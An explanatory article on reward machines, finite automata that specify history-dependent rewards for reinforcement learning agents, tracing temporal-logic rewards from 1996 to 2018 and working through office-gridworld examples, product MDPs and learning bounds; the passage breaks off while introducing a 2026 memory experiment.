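# Reward machines: rewards specified by finite automata, and what they can express

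## Background: rewards, histories and finite automata

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that computes rewards for a reinforcement learning agent, a program that acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The machine reads high-level events from the environment, such as "got coffee", and changes state when certain events occur, so the reward it outputs can depend on something that happened many steps ago. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced the idea in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They argued that somebody has to program the reward, even for a robot in the real world, so there is little reason to hide how it works from the learner.

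Underneath lie a standard model of sequential decisions and a much older theory of finite automata.

### Markov decision processes and Q-learning

Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a | s) assigns a probability to every action in every state.

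The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the fourth step contributes 0.9³ = 0.729 to the return, and the same reward on the sixth step contributes 0.59. Discounting thus favours shorter routes to a reward without an explicit penalty for delay. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state.

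The Q-value of a state and action is the expected return from taking that action in that state and following a given policy afterwards. For an optimal policy the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ],

where the sum runs over all next states s′ and the maximum over all next actions a′. Whoever has these values can act optimally by taking the action with the highest one in each state.

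A reinforcement learning agent starts out knowing neither p nor r, so it cannot solve the equation directly. Q-learning, for which Watkins and Dayan gave a convergence proof in 1992, builds up an estimate q(s, a) from experience. After each step the algorithm nudges one entry of a table towards what the step suggests:

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves toward the target. Suppose the current estimate is 0.4, the step gave no reward, and the best estimate in the new state is 0.8. With γ = 0.9 the target is 0.72, and with α = 0.5 the estimate rises to 0.56. In this way a reward at the end of a route spreads backwards, one step at a time, to the states that lead to it.

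The update uses the table's value for the best next action, whatever the agent actually does next. Q-learning can therefore learn about the optimal policy from steps that another policy produced, such as random exploration, an old log, or an agent's work on a different task. Methods with this property are called off-policy, and much of the usefulness of reward machines in learning depends on it. The table converges to the optimal values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks suitably. To keep trying every action, agents commonly take a random action with a small probability ε and the action with the highest value in the table otherwise. A table is impractical for large state spaces, so deep Q-networks replace it with a neural network, which keeps the method off-policy but loses the guarantee of convergence (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues,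 *Reward Machines*, 2020).

### The office gridworld

The 2018 paper also introduced the example that the field has used ever since, a small office building laid out as a grid. The agent moves up, down, left or right. It picks up coffee by stepping on a coffee machine, picks up mail at the mail room, and delivers what it carries by reaching the office. It breaks any decoration it steps on. Four other locations are labeled A, B, C and D. Toro Icarte and colleagues used four tasks in their experiments: bring coffee to the office, bring the mail, bring both, and patrol A, B, C and D, all without breaking a decoration.

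*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact version. The grid is 12 by 9 cells, every move succeeds unless a wall blocks it, and the state is the agent's position. That makes 108 states and, with four actions, a Q-table of 432 entries. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) uses the same building for a task in which the agent must patrol the four letters, then collect mail and coffee in either order, and then go to the office. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) adds a version with continuous positions.

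An event is a high-level fact that is true or false at a step. The office gridworld has eight: coffee, mail, office, decoration, A, B, C and D. A labelling function returns the set of events that are true for a given transition. A step left from cell (4, 6) to cell (3, 6), which has a coffee machine, yields the set {coffee}, and a step onto bare floor yields the empty set. In the 2018 paper, the labelling function depended only on the state the agent had reached. *LTL and Beyond* (2019), a paper on writing rewards in formal languages, made it depend on the whole transition, so that a movement could also count as an event.

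### Rewards that depend on history

The function r(s, a, s′) in an MDP is a Markov reward because it depends only on the current transition. Such a reward cannot specify the coffee errand. Parac and colleagues trace a run that starts at (4, 6), goes left to the coffee machine at (3, 6), returns to (4, 6), and goes down twice, through (4, 5), to the office at (4, 4). The last step should give a reward of 1. If the agent instead goes straight down twice from (4, 6), it arrives without coffee, and the last step should give 0. But both runs end with the same transition, from (4, 5) down to (4, 4), so a Markov reward must give both last steps the same value. A value of 1 would reward the agent for arriving without coffee, and two steps sooner, while a value of 0 would leave the delivery unrewarded.

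Splitting the reward does not help. Suppose the agent gets 0.5 each time it steps onto the coffee machine and 0.5 for reaching the office, which ends the run. With γ = 0.9, an agent that steps on and off the coffee machine forever gets 0.5 every second step, for a return of about 2.6, while an agent that delivers the coffee gets a return of 0.86.

The same difficulty affects behaviour as well as reward. The successful run passes through (4, 6) twice and has to turn left the first time and go down the second. A deterministic policy that sees only the position must do the same thing on both visits, so it cannot follow this route.

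A reward is history-dependent, or "non-Markovian", if it depends on earlier states and actions as well as the current transition. Formally, it is a function that maps each finite history of states and actions to a number, and the return sums these numbers with the same discounting as before. *LTL and Beyond* notes that the agent then generally needs a strategy that maps histories to actions, rather than an ordinary policy, which maps only the current state to an action.

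A reward can depend on history because the state contains too little information. If the state records whether the agent has coffee as well as its position, the gridworld has 216 states, the two runs end in different transitions, and the reward is Markov again. For one errand, a programmer can add this bit by hand. The patrol needs a record of which letters the agent has already reached, and a longer errand needs a longer record. A reward machine is a systematic way to supply such a record. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes its role as providing enough memory to make a history-dependent reward Markov again.

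### Finite automata and regular languages

Automata theory studies strings of letters drawn from a finite set called an alphabet. For a reward machine, each letter is a set of events, so eight events give 2⁸ = 256 possible letters. A run of the environment produces one letter per step. The coffee errand needs only three kinds of letter: c when the agent is at a coffee machine, o when it is at the office, and n otherwise.

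A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states, one of which is the start, a rule that fixes the next state for every pair of current state and letter, and a set of accepting states. It reads a string from left to right and accepts it if the state after the last letter is an accepting one. Three states suffice for "coffee, and later the office":

| State | after c | after o | after n |
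|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: no coffee yet (start) | u₁ | u₀ | u₀ |
| u₁: has coffee | u₁ | u₂ | u₁ |
| u₂: delivered (accepting) | u₂ | u₂ | u₂ |

The successful run above yields the string n c n n o, if the starting cell also contributes a letter. The automaton begins in u₀, stays there on n, moves to u₁ on c, stays in u₁ for two steps on bare floor, and reaches u₂ on o, so it accepts. The run without coffee yields n n o, and all three letters leave the automaton in u₀. The automaton also accepts o c o, because the early visit to the office has no effect. A rule against breaking decorations would need another letter and a fourth state, a trap that the automaton enters when a decoration breaks and never leaves.

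The automaton's state records only how much of the errand is done, not the agent's positions, the number of steps, or how often the agent passed the coffee machine. A reward machine has the same structure of states and transitions, but it outputs a reward at every step, whereas an automaton only accepts or rejects the run at the end.

Regular expressions describe sets of strings in a different way. They start from single letters and combine them by putting one expression after another, by choosing between expressions (a vertical bar), and by repeating an expression any number of times, including none (a star). The coffee errand becomes

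`(o|n)* c (c|n)* o (c|o|n)*`

This expression matches any number of steps without coffee, then coffee, then any number of steps without the office, then the office, then anything. A set of strings is a regular language if some finite automaton accepts exactly the strings in it. Regular expressions describe exactly the regular languages. Many sets are not regular. For example, no finite automaton accepts exactly the strings with equal numbers of coffees and mails, because the difference between the two counts can grow without limit while the number of states stays fixed.

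### Temporal logic on finite and infinite runs

Few people would choose to write an office rule as a regular expression. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for the verification of computer programs, stays nearer to ordinary speech. Its formulas combine events with "and", "or" and "not", and with operators about time. Each operator applies at a given step of the run:

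- "next φ", or X φ, is true if φ holds at the following step.
- "φ until ψ", or φ U ψ, is true if ψ holds now or at some later step and φ holds at every step before that.
- "eventually φ", or F φ, is true if φ holds now or at some later step. It abbreviates "true until φ".
- "always φ", or G φ, is true if φ holds now and at every later step, which is to say that "not φ" never happens.

F(coffee and F office) means that the agent gets coffee and then goes to the office. Adding G(not decoration) with an "and" also requires the agent to avoid decorations. The formula (not office) U coffee forbids visiting the office before getting coffee, which the first formula allows, but it doesn't require going to the office afterwards.

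The wording of a formula can greatly affect its length. For the errand with both coffee and mail, Alechina and Logan's *Lecture 2*, a university lecture on reward machines, lists both orders, coffee then mail or mail then coffee, each followed by the office. Listing every order of ten items would take over three million branches. *LTL and Beyond* uses a conjunction for a similar task with wood and iron, and the same form works for the errand: F(coffee and F office) and F(mail and F office). The last visit to the office comes after both pickups, whichever came first, and ten items need only ten clauses.

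Pnueli's logic applies to runs that never end. Many reinforcement learning tasks do end, and a variant, LTLf, applies the same formulas to finite runs, where some of them change meaning. At the last step of a finite run, "next φ" is false for every φ, even one that is trivially true, because there is no next step. On an infinite run, G F office ("always eventually the office") requires the agent to return to the office infinitely often. On a finite run, it requires only that the agent be in the office at the last step. At that step "eventually" can only mean "now", and an agent that ends in the office also satisfies "eventually the office" at every earlier step.

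Some formulas about infinite runs can be decided after finitely many steps, while others cannot. Once the agent reaches the office, F office is true however the run continues. Breaking a decoration makes G(not decoration) false, but no finite prefix of the run can confirm that formula. No finite prefix can confirm or refute G F office. *LTL and Beyond* identifies the formulas that a finite prefix can confirm (co-safe) and those that a finite prefix can refute (safe), because for each kind an ordinary finite automaton can recognise the prefixes that decide the formula.

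Every LTLf formula has a finite automaton that accepts exactly the runs on which the formula is true, but some finite automata have no equivalent LTLf formula. For example, no LTLf formula is true on exactly the runs with an even number of steps, though an automaton with two states can recognize them. De Giacomo and Vardi's 2013 paper *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* showed this limitation of LTLf and proposed LDLf, a richer logic that is exactly as expressive as finite automata.

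Even on finite runs, rewarding an agent whenever a formula is true can reward the same achievement repeatedly. Suppose the agent receives 1 at each step where its history so far satisfies F(coffee and F office). Once it has delivered the coffee, every longer history also satisfies the formula, so the agent keeps receiving 1 per step for doing nothing. *LTL and Beyond* prevents this by adding a clause requiring that, from the coffee onwards, the agent is at the office at the final step of the history and at no earlier step, so the delivery is rewarded only once.

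## From temporal-logic rewards in 1996 to the reward machine of 2018

The work that led to reward machines began in planning, where the transition probabilities and the reward are known and the only task is to compute a good policy. About twenty years later, it expanded to include learning.

### Formula-and-reward pairs

In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) considered a robot that brings coffee on request. It should earn a reward for a delivery only if somebody asked for coffee, perhaps within the last k steps. A designer can add a state variable that records the request, but Bacchus et al. thought that this takes "considerable cleverness" in general, especially if the state space has to stay small. A designer also can't list the reward for every history, because there are infinitely many.

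They proposed a short list of pairs instead, each consisting of a temporal-logic formula φᵢ and a number rᵢ. After every step, the agent receives the sum of the numbers whose formulas are true of the history so far:

R(s₀, …, sₙ) = Σ rᵢ, over all i for which φᵢ is true of s₀, …, sₙ

The formulas are written in a version of LTL whose operators refer to the past. "Previously φ" is true if φ held one step ago, "once φ" if φ holds now or held earlier, and "φ since ψ" if ψ held at some point and φ has held at every step after it. Bacchus and colleagues preferred the past tense because an agent should earn rewards for what has happened. A formula about the past is either true or false at the current step, whatever the agent does next.

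They then worked through the things a designer might mean by "reward the agent for reaching goal G", some of them in response to a command C:

| Formula | When the agent receives r |
|---|---|
| G | at every step where G holds |
| G and not previously once G | only at the first step where G holds |
| once G | at that step and at every later one |
| G and once C | at every step where G holds, from the first command onwards |
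| G and previously (not G since C) | at the first step where G holds after a command |

The first formula encourages the agent to stay in a G state for as long as it can, which suits keeping a room tidy but not delivering coffee. Several pairs together can express a preference for speed. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 if it reaches G exactly one step after the command, another 1 if it does so within two steps, and another 1 if within three. A response after one step then earns a total of 3, after two steps 2, and after three steps 1.

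Bacchus and colleagues also gave an algorithm that converts such a problem into an ordinary MDP by labeling each state with the relevant history. They claimed only that their logic could capture a large and useful class of rewards, not every interesting one.

### A symbol for "reward now"

In *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2006) considered planners that search forward from the initial state, visit only part of the state space and return the best policy they have when time runs out. The 1996 algorithm suited such planners badly because it did most of its work before the search could start. Their examples were also more demanding, such as rewarding a care robot for making sure that a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours, and penalizing it if the patient takes the pill more often.

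They returned to formulas about the future and added a symbol, $, which stands for "the agent receives the reward now". The formula "always (p implies $)" rewards the agent whenever p holds, while "(not p) until (p and $)" rewards it only the first time. "Until" is weak here, so p does not have to happen.

A procedure called progression turns these formulas into rewards. After each state it rewrites the formula into whatever must hold from the next state on, and this remaining formula serves as the memory. It checks whether the formula can still be true without a reward, and gives one only if it can't. Take the second formula, with p standing for a delivery. Before the delivery, p is false, so "not p" holds, the formula stays unchanged, and the agent gets no reward. At the delivery, p is true. Without a reward, neither "not p" nor "p and $" would hold and the formula would be false, so the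 procedure gives a reward. The remaining formula is then trivially true and never triggers another reward.

The dollar sign also lets a designer write formulas that make no sense as rewards. Thiébaux and colleagues point out that "(next p) implies $" rewards the agent now for something that happens one step later, and that "always (p implies $) or always (not p implies $)" doesn't determine which of two behaviours earns the reward. They defined a decidable class of well-behaved formulas and told users to stay within it. Their planning software, the first reported for history-dependent rewards, took second place in two parts of the First International Probabilistic Planning Competition.

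### One automaton per formula

At a 2015 conference, the computer scientist Michael Littman argued that designers may find it easier to reward temporal properties than states. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018), in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, took up that suggestion and returned to specifying rewards as lists of formulas and numbers. They wrote the formulas in LDLf, the logic on finite runs that is as expressive as finite automata, and used it to restate twelve reward patterns from the 1996 and 2006 papers.

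In their example, a physician should repeatedly check a patient and then update the record, and should upload the records to a server from time to time and always at the end. If a is the check, b the update and c the upload, the LDLf formula is `⟨((a; b)*; c)*⟩end`, where the semicolon means "followed by". The LTLf version needs five clauses. If a, b and c can be true at the same step, it gets longer, and in some cases no LTLf version exists.

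Brafman and colleagues translated each formula into its own finite automaton and ran all of them alongside the environment. Whenever a step leaves automaton i in an accepting state, the agent receives reward rᵢ. A designer can add a reward by adding one automaton, without changing the others. Together, the automata and their rewards form what was later called a simple reward machine.

An earlier version of the paper, *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017), also covered rewards for a whole run. The designer adds a "stop" action that ends the run, and the agent is rewarded only then, for the formulas that are true at that point. This changes the best behaviour, because an agent rewarded at each step keeps the reward from a formula that later becomes false, while an agent rewarded only at the end must make as many formulas as possible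 true at the same time. The 2017 version noted that the reward for a complete run comes as a "surprise" on the last action, with nothing earlier to guide a search or a learner. It left reinforcement learning to future work.

### Showing the learner the code

The same four researchers presented two answers in Stockholm in July 2018, at two conferences held over the same days. In *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) gave the agent its tasks as LTL formulas and proposed LPOPL, a learning algorithm that combines progression with off-policy learning. Once the agent has coffee, F(coffee and F office) progresses to F office, which is itself a task and may also be what remains of another formula. They reported that LPOPL kept its convergence guarantees and beat the best earlier method on randomly generated grids in the style of Minecraft.

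In the other paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines, arguing that a programmed reward need not be hidden from the learner. They point out that in the usual setup, the agent can only ask the reward function for the reward in its current situation. On the coffee errand it sees 0, 0, 0 and then 1, and cannot tell from these rewards that the task has two stages. An agent with access to a reward machine can look up the reward for any event in any machine state, including states it is not in, and a learning algorithm can exploit that.

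The argument applies only when the reward is written as code that can be shown to the agent, not when it comes from a person's ratings. In the 2022 journal version, Toro Icarte and colleagues say only that users have to program the reward in "most" applications. Even when the reward is programmed, somebody must also supply the labelling function.

They also claimed that their machines could reward behaviour "to varying degrees" in ways that earlier approaches could not express. They were comparing their machines with methods for learners, which start from a sequence of subgoals or an LTL formula and generate a reward for fulfilling it. The claim is too strong for the planning literature, where the graded coffee reward of 1996 already gave a reward of 3, 2 or 1 depending on speed. Planners did lack an output richer than a number, which the general form of the reward machine provides.

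### The definition

A reward machine needs a finite set P of events and an environment with states S and actions A. In the 2018 definition it has four parts: a finite set U of machine states, an initial machine state u₀, a transition function δᵤ and a reward output δᵣ. The labelling function L connects the machine to the environment. One step goes as follows:

1. The agent takes action a in environment state s and reaches s′.
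2. The labelling function returns the set of events that are true, L(s′).
3. The machine moves from its current state u to u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s′)).
4. The machine outputs a Markov reward function r = δᵣ(u, u′), and the agent receives the number r(s, a, s′).

In a simple reward machine, every output is a constant function, so in effect the machine outputs a number.

The journal version changed several details. In the table, 2ᴾ stands for the collection of all sets of events.

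| | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the machine | U, u₀, δᵤ, δᵣ | U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ |
| Terminal states | none | a finite set F, separate from U |
| Transition function | U × 2ᴾ → U | U × 2ᴾ → U ∪ F |
| Reward output | one Markov reward function for each pair (u, u′) | one Markov reward function for each u |
| Output of a simple machine | one number for each pair (u, u′) | one number for each u and each set of events |
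| Labelling function | S → 2ᴾ | S × A × S → 2ᴾ |

Entering a terminal state ends the run. A task that never ends has an empty F.

The 2022 change to the definition of simple machines can reduce the number of states needed. Suppose that delivering coffee to one office is worth 1, delivering it to another is worth 2, and either delivery completes the task. In a simple machine of 2018, the reward depends only on the states a transition starts and ends in, so the two deliveries must lead to different final states. In the 2022 version, both can lead to the same one.

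### Outputs on edges and outputs on states

In automata theory, a Mealy machine attaches outputs to its edges, so each output depends on the current state and the letter read, while a Moore machine attaches outputs to its states. The reward machine of 2018 was a Mealy machine whose outputs were reward functions. In the 2022 definition, terminal states aside, the general reward machine is a Moore machine that outputs reward functions, and the simple reward machine is a Mealy machine that outputs numbers.

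This seems to make simple machines a different species, but Toro Icarte and colleagues show that they are a special case. A reward function takes the whole transition (s, a, s′) as its input. It can therefore apply the labelling function itself, see which edge the machine is about to follow, and return the number on that edge. Formally, given a simple machine with output δᵣ, the equivalent general machine has the output

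δᵣ′(u)(s, a, s′) = δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′))

For the state "has coffee", this function returns 1 if the labelling function outputs the office and no decoration, and 0 otherwise. The same method converts any machine with reward functions on its edges into one with reward functions on its states, reducing their number from one per edge to one per state.

When the outputs are plain numbers, the trick isn't available, and putting them on the edges can save states. If each state carried a fixed number that the agent received on entering it, a patrol of four letters would need five states instead of four. The fifth would mean "has just completed a lap" and carry the reward of 1, but otherwise behave like the start state.

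A simple machine is defined only in terms of events, so a designer can reuse it unchanged in another building with the same events. A general machine can express more within one environment. For example, it could subtract 0.1 from the reward for each step through a crowded corridor, but only while the agent is carrying coffee.

### Coffee without breaking a decoration

The first machine in the 2018 paper has four states: u₀ (no coffee yet, the start), u₁ (has coffee), u₂ (has broken a decoration) and u₃ (has delivered).

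- From u₀, coffee leads to u₁ and a decoration leads to u₂. Otherwise the machine stays in u₀. All three edges pay 0.
- From u₁, the office leads to u₃ and pays 1. A decoration leads to u₂ and pays 0. Otherwise the machine stays in u₁ and pays 0.
- The machine never leaves u₂ or u₃, and both pay 0 forever.

Take the successful four-step coffee run from before. The machine reads events only after a move, so the starting cell contributes nothing.

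| Step | Events | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {coffee} | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| 2 | none | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| 3 | none | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| 4 | {office} | u₁ → u₃ | 1 |

Now suppose that the agent gets the coffee, takes a different way and steps on a decoration before it reaches the office.

| Step | Events | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {coffee} | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| 2 | none | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
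| 3 | {decoration} | u₁ → u₂ | 0 |
| 4 | none | u₂ → u₂ | 0 |
| 5 | {office} | u₂ → u₂ | 0 |

The agent arrives at the office with coffee, as in the first run, but the machine is in u₂, so the agent gets no reward. Because no edge carries a penalty, an agent that breaks a decoration loses only the reward it could still have earned, and one with no chance of delivering would have no reason to be careful. A designer who cares about the decorations for their own sake could put a reward of −1 on the edges into u₂.

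In the 2022 version, u₂ and u₃ become terminal states, and the second run ends at step 3. The edge with reward 1 also requires that no decoration break at that step. The 2018 edge required only reaching the office, which is equivalent in a building where no cell contains both an office and a decoration.

### Coffee and mail, and an endless patrol

The machine for bringing both coffee and mail looks like a diamond. Coffee leads from the start state u₀ to u₁, and mail leads from u₀ to u₂. Mail then leads from u₁ to u₃, and coffee leads from u₂ to u₃, where the agent has both. Reaching the office leads from u₃ to u₄ and gives a reward of 1. All other edges give 0, and this machine has no rule about decorations. Since either order works, the agent can fetch the closer item first.

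The diamond assumes that no cell offers both coffee and mail. If one did, both edges out of u₀ would apply at once, and the designer would need a direct edge from u₀ to u₃. The diamond also grows quickly with the number of items. A machine that accepts ten items in any order needs a state for every subset the agent may have collected, which makes 1,024 states before the delivery.

The patrol machine is a ring of four states with no terminal state. A leads from u₀ to u₁, B from u₁ to u₂, C from u₂ to u₃, and D from u₃ back to u₀. Only the last edge gives a reward, which is 1. Any other event leaves the machine in its current state, so reaching D early earns no reward but loses no progress. With γ = 0.9 and 20 steps per lap, the return is 0.9¹⁹ / (1 − 0.9²⁰), or about 0.154, of which the first lap contributes 0.135.

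An agent that walks the circuit backwards, from D to C to B to A, also gets some reward. On its first lap only A moves the machine, on the second only B, and on the third only C. On the fourth lap D gives a reward of 1, and A then moves the machine to u₁ again, so from then on the agent gets 1 on every third lap. No list of formula-and-reward pairs in the past-time logic of 1996 reproduces this exactly. Like LTLf, that logic cannot tell even numbers of steps from odd ones, as Thiébaux and colleagues note, and for the same reason it cannot count laps in threes. After enough identical laps, one more lap no longer changes whether a given formula is true at the end, but the four-state machine still gives its reward only on every third lap.

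## Turning the machine into a Markov reward on a larger state space

One extra bit, "has coffee", was enough to make the reward for the coffee errand Markov again. For any reward machine, the machine state can serve the same purpose.

### The product MDP

Toro Icarte and colleagues build the larger MDP from pairs ⟨s, u⟩ of an environment state and a machine state, terminal states included. The actions and the discount factor stay the same. The transition probabilities and rewards are

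p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

r′(⟨s, u⟩, a, ⟨s′, u′⟩) = δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′)

For a simple machine, the reward is the number δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)). Once u is terminal, the machine stays there and every reward is 0.

The environment is the only source of randomness in this product MDP. Once it has produced s′, the labelling function determines the events and the events determine u′, so each s′ allows only one next pair ⟨s′, u′⟩. On the coffee errand, the last step from (4, 5) down to the office now earns 1 if it starts from ⟨(4, 5), u₁⟩ and 0 if it starts from ⟨(4, 5), u₀⟩.

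Every policy has the same expected return in both descriptions because their runs match one to one. In any run s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … of the environment, the machine starts in u₀ and each transition determines its next state, so exactly one sequence of machine states belongs to the run. Adding those states gives a run of the product, and deleting them gives back the original run. *Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2012) describes this match for an earlier version of the construction.

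The two runs are also equally likely. Under a policy π(a | s, u), the probability of the first n steps is the product of the terms π(aₜ | sₜ, uₜ) · p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) in either description. The runs earn the same reward at every step by the definition of r′, so their returns are equal, and the expected returns are too. The same holds if the policy depends on the whole history instead of the current pair, because the history determines the machine states. Therefore no policy in the environment can beat the best policy in the product, however much memory it uses.

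### A machine with one state

Any Markov reward R is a reward machine with a single state u₀ and output δᵣ(u₀) = R. Conversely, a machine with one state outputs the same reward function at every step, so its reward is Markov. Its product with the environment has one state ⟨s, u₀⟩ for each environment state s, so the product is the original MDP with its states relabeled.

A simple machine with one state can do less, because it must give the same reward to any two transitions with the same events.

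### A corridor with five cells

Suppose a corridor has five cells, with a coffee machine in cell 1 and the office in cell 5. The agent starts in cell 3 without coffee and can move left or right. The reward machine has two states, u₀ (no coffee) and u₁ (has coffee). Reaching the office in u₁ gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and every other step gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

From cell 3 without coffee, the fastest delivery takes two steps left and four steps right. The reward arrives on the sixth step and is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.590. Counting steps in the same way gives the best achievable return from every pair:

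| | Cell 1 (coffee) | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 (office) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: no coffee | – | 0.656 | 0.590 | 0.531 | 0.478 |
| u₁: has coffee | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1.000 | – |

The two dashes mark pairs that never occur, because an agent that arrives in cell 1 has coffee and an agent that arrives in cell 5 with coffee has finished.

By the Bellman equation, the Q-value of a move that earns nothing is 0.9 times the value of the pair it leads to. For cell 3 this gives:

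| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| u₀: no coffee | 0.9 × 0.656 = 0.590 | 0.9 × 0.531 = 0.478 |
| u₁: has coffee | 0.9 × 0.810 = 0.729 | 0.9 × 1.000 = 0.900 |

The best action in cell 3 is left without coffee and right with it.

### What carries over, and what it costs

A finite MDP with discounted Markov rewards always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. In the product, the current state is the pair ⟨s, u⟩, so the agent needs no memory beyond the machine state u, which it updates after each step. *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) extends this to machines that allow several next states for the same events. There the agent chooses the next machine state together with its action, and some optimal strategy again makes a fixed choice for each pair.

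Learning results also carry over to the product. Toro Icarte and colleagues use ordinary Q-learning on it as their baseline, with a table q(s, u, a) in place of q(s, a), and the convergence guarantee applies unchanged. The limits of Markov rewards remain, because the agent still maximises an expected discounted sum and some objectives do not have that form. The construction also requires finitely many machine states, which rules out an unbounded counter or stack.

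Adding the machine's state to the environment's state makes the Q-table larger. With the coffee-and-mail machine, which has four states before the delivery, the Q-table for the office grows from 432 entries to 1,728. With the 1,024 machine states for ten items in any order, the office has 110,592 pairs of environment and machine states. Separate automata also multiply the number of states. In the construction of Brafman and colleagues, each product state contains the state of every automaton, so ten formulas with three-state automata can produce up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations for each environment state.

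Many of these pairs are often unnecessary. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* proves that a smallest equivalent MDP exists. This MDP contains only pairs the agent can reach, and it merges two pairs with the same environment state if they lead to the same rewards on every continuation. In the four-state coffee machine from 2018, "has broken a decoration" and "has delivered" both give reward 0 forever, so the smallest MDP merges them at every position.

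A larger table also takes longer to learn if the learner ignores that it combines environment states with machine states. Theorists measure this by regret, the total return a learner loses over all its episodes because it has not yet found the optimal policy. Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, consider episodes of H steps, with O environment states, Q machine states, A actions and T steps in total. A standard learner that treats the product as an unknown MDP cannot guarantee regret below the order of √(HQOAT). Lin and Zhang give an algorithm whose regret bound has a leading term of √(HOAT), which does not depend on Q.

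The only unknown part of p′ is p(s′ | s, a), which is the same in every machine state. The algorithm therefore keeps a single estimate of p, based on all its steps, and combines it with the known machine. This reduces the experience it needs but not the computation, because it still has to compute a value for every pair. (The next section describes how Q-learning gets a similar benefit by relabelling experience.)

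The leading term of the guarantee dominates only if T is at least H³O³A². For the office, with 108 positions, four actions and episodes of 100 steps, that is about 2 × 10¹³ steps. In the paper's experiments the algorithm beat earlier methods, which suggests that its advantage appears well before T is that large.

Lin and Zhang also allow the machine to move at random. In their warehouse example, an item is not ready with probability 0.2, and the robot has to wait. The product MDP works as before, except that p′ gains a factor for the probability of the machine's move. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) gives bounds for random machines that contain the sum of one term for the environment and another for the machine. Both terms are multiplied by the diameter of the product MDP, which measures how long the agent needs to get from one pair to another, so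 a machine with long tasks can still make learning slow.

### When the agent cannot see the machine state

If a designer uses the machine to compute the reward but shows the agent only the environment state s, the agent faces a partially observable MDP (POMDP) whose true state is the pair ⟨s, u⟩.

In the corridor, as in the office, a deterministic policy that depends only on position never delivers, because it goes left in cell 2 on the way back too. An agent that moves uniformly at random in the three middle cells has an expected return of about 0.15. Choosing the best probabilities for each cell raises this to about 0.16, compared with 0.59 for an agent that sees the machine state.

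An agent with memory can do as well as one that sees the machine state u, because its history determines u. In the corridor it needs a single bit, which records whether it has been in cell 1. The hard part is learning which bit to keep. Fetching the coffee gives a reward of 0, like every other step before the delivery, so the agent has no sign that this step is worth remembering until a reward arrives at least four steps later. If the machine moves at random, as in the warehouse, the history of positions may not determine the machine state.

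The environment can also hide things, and showing the agent the machine state doesn't always help with that. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three rooms off a hallway. A button in one room makes a cookie appear at random in either the green room or the blue room, and the agent sees only the room it is in. Eating the cookie gives a reward of 1. This reward is Markov, and a machine with one state can produce it, but that machine doesn't help the agent find the cookie. A machine with four states can produce the same reward and also track what the agent knows: there is no cookie, the cookie is in one of the two rooms, it is in the green room, or it is in the blue room.

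They call a machine perfect if the current observation, the machine state and the action predict the next observation and reward as well as the whole history does:

Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | o₀, a₀, …, oₜ, aₜ) = Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | oₜ, uₜ, aₜ)

With a perfect machine, the problem is Markov over pairs of observation and machine state, and an optimal policy on those pairs is optimal among all policies. A perfect machine exists whenever the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs, where a belief is a probability distribution over hidden states.

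Without that condition, a finite machine may not be able to reproduce even the expected return. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, prove this with an example in which the agent guesses the side of a hidden coin. The agent can peek any number of times before guessing, each peek shows the true side with probability q, and a correct guess earns a reward of 1. If q is 0.8, the agent can be 80% sure after one peek, 94% after two that agree and 98% after three. A machine whose only input is the peeks must reward a guess with its expected value. That value is different after every number of matching peeks, so the machine needs infinitely many states.

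### An experiment on learned memory

Most of that study, published in August 2026, tests how well neural networks learn the memory that a task requires, and when a reward for exploring helps them. None of the networks received a machine state. Five of the six had a recurrent memory, a set of numbers that the network updates at each step and carries to the next, and the sixth had no memory. The five recurrent networks were two older designs (GRU and LSTM) and three newer ones (RetNet, GatedDeltaNet and Mamba-2).

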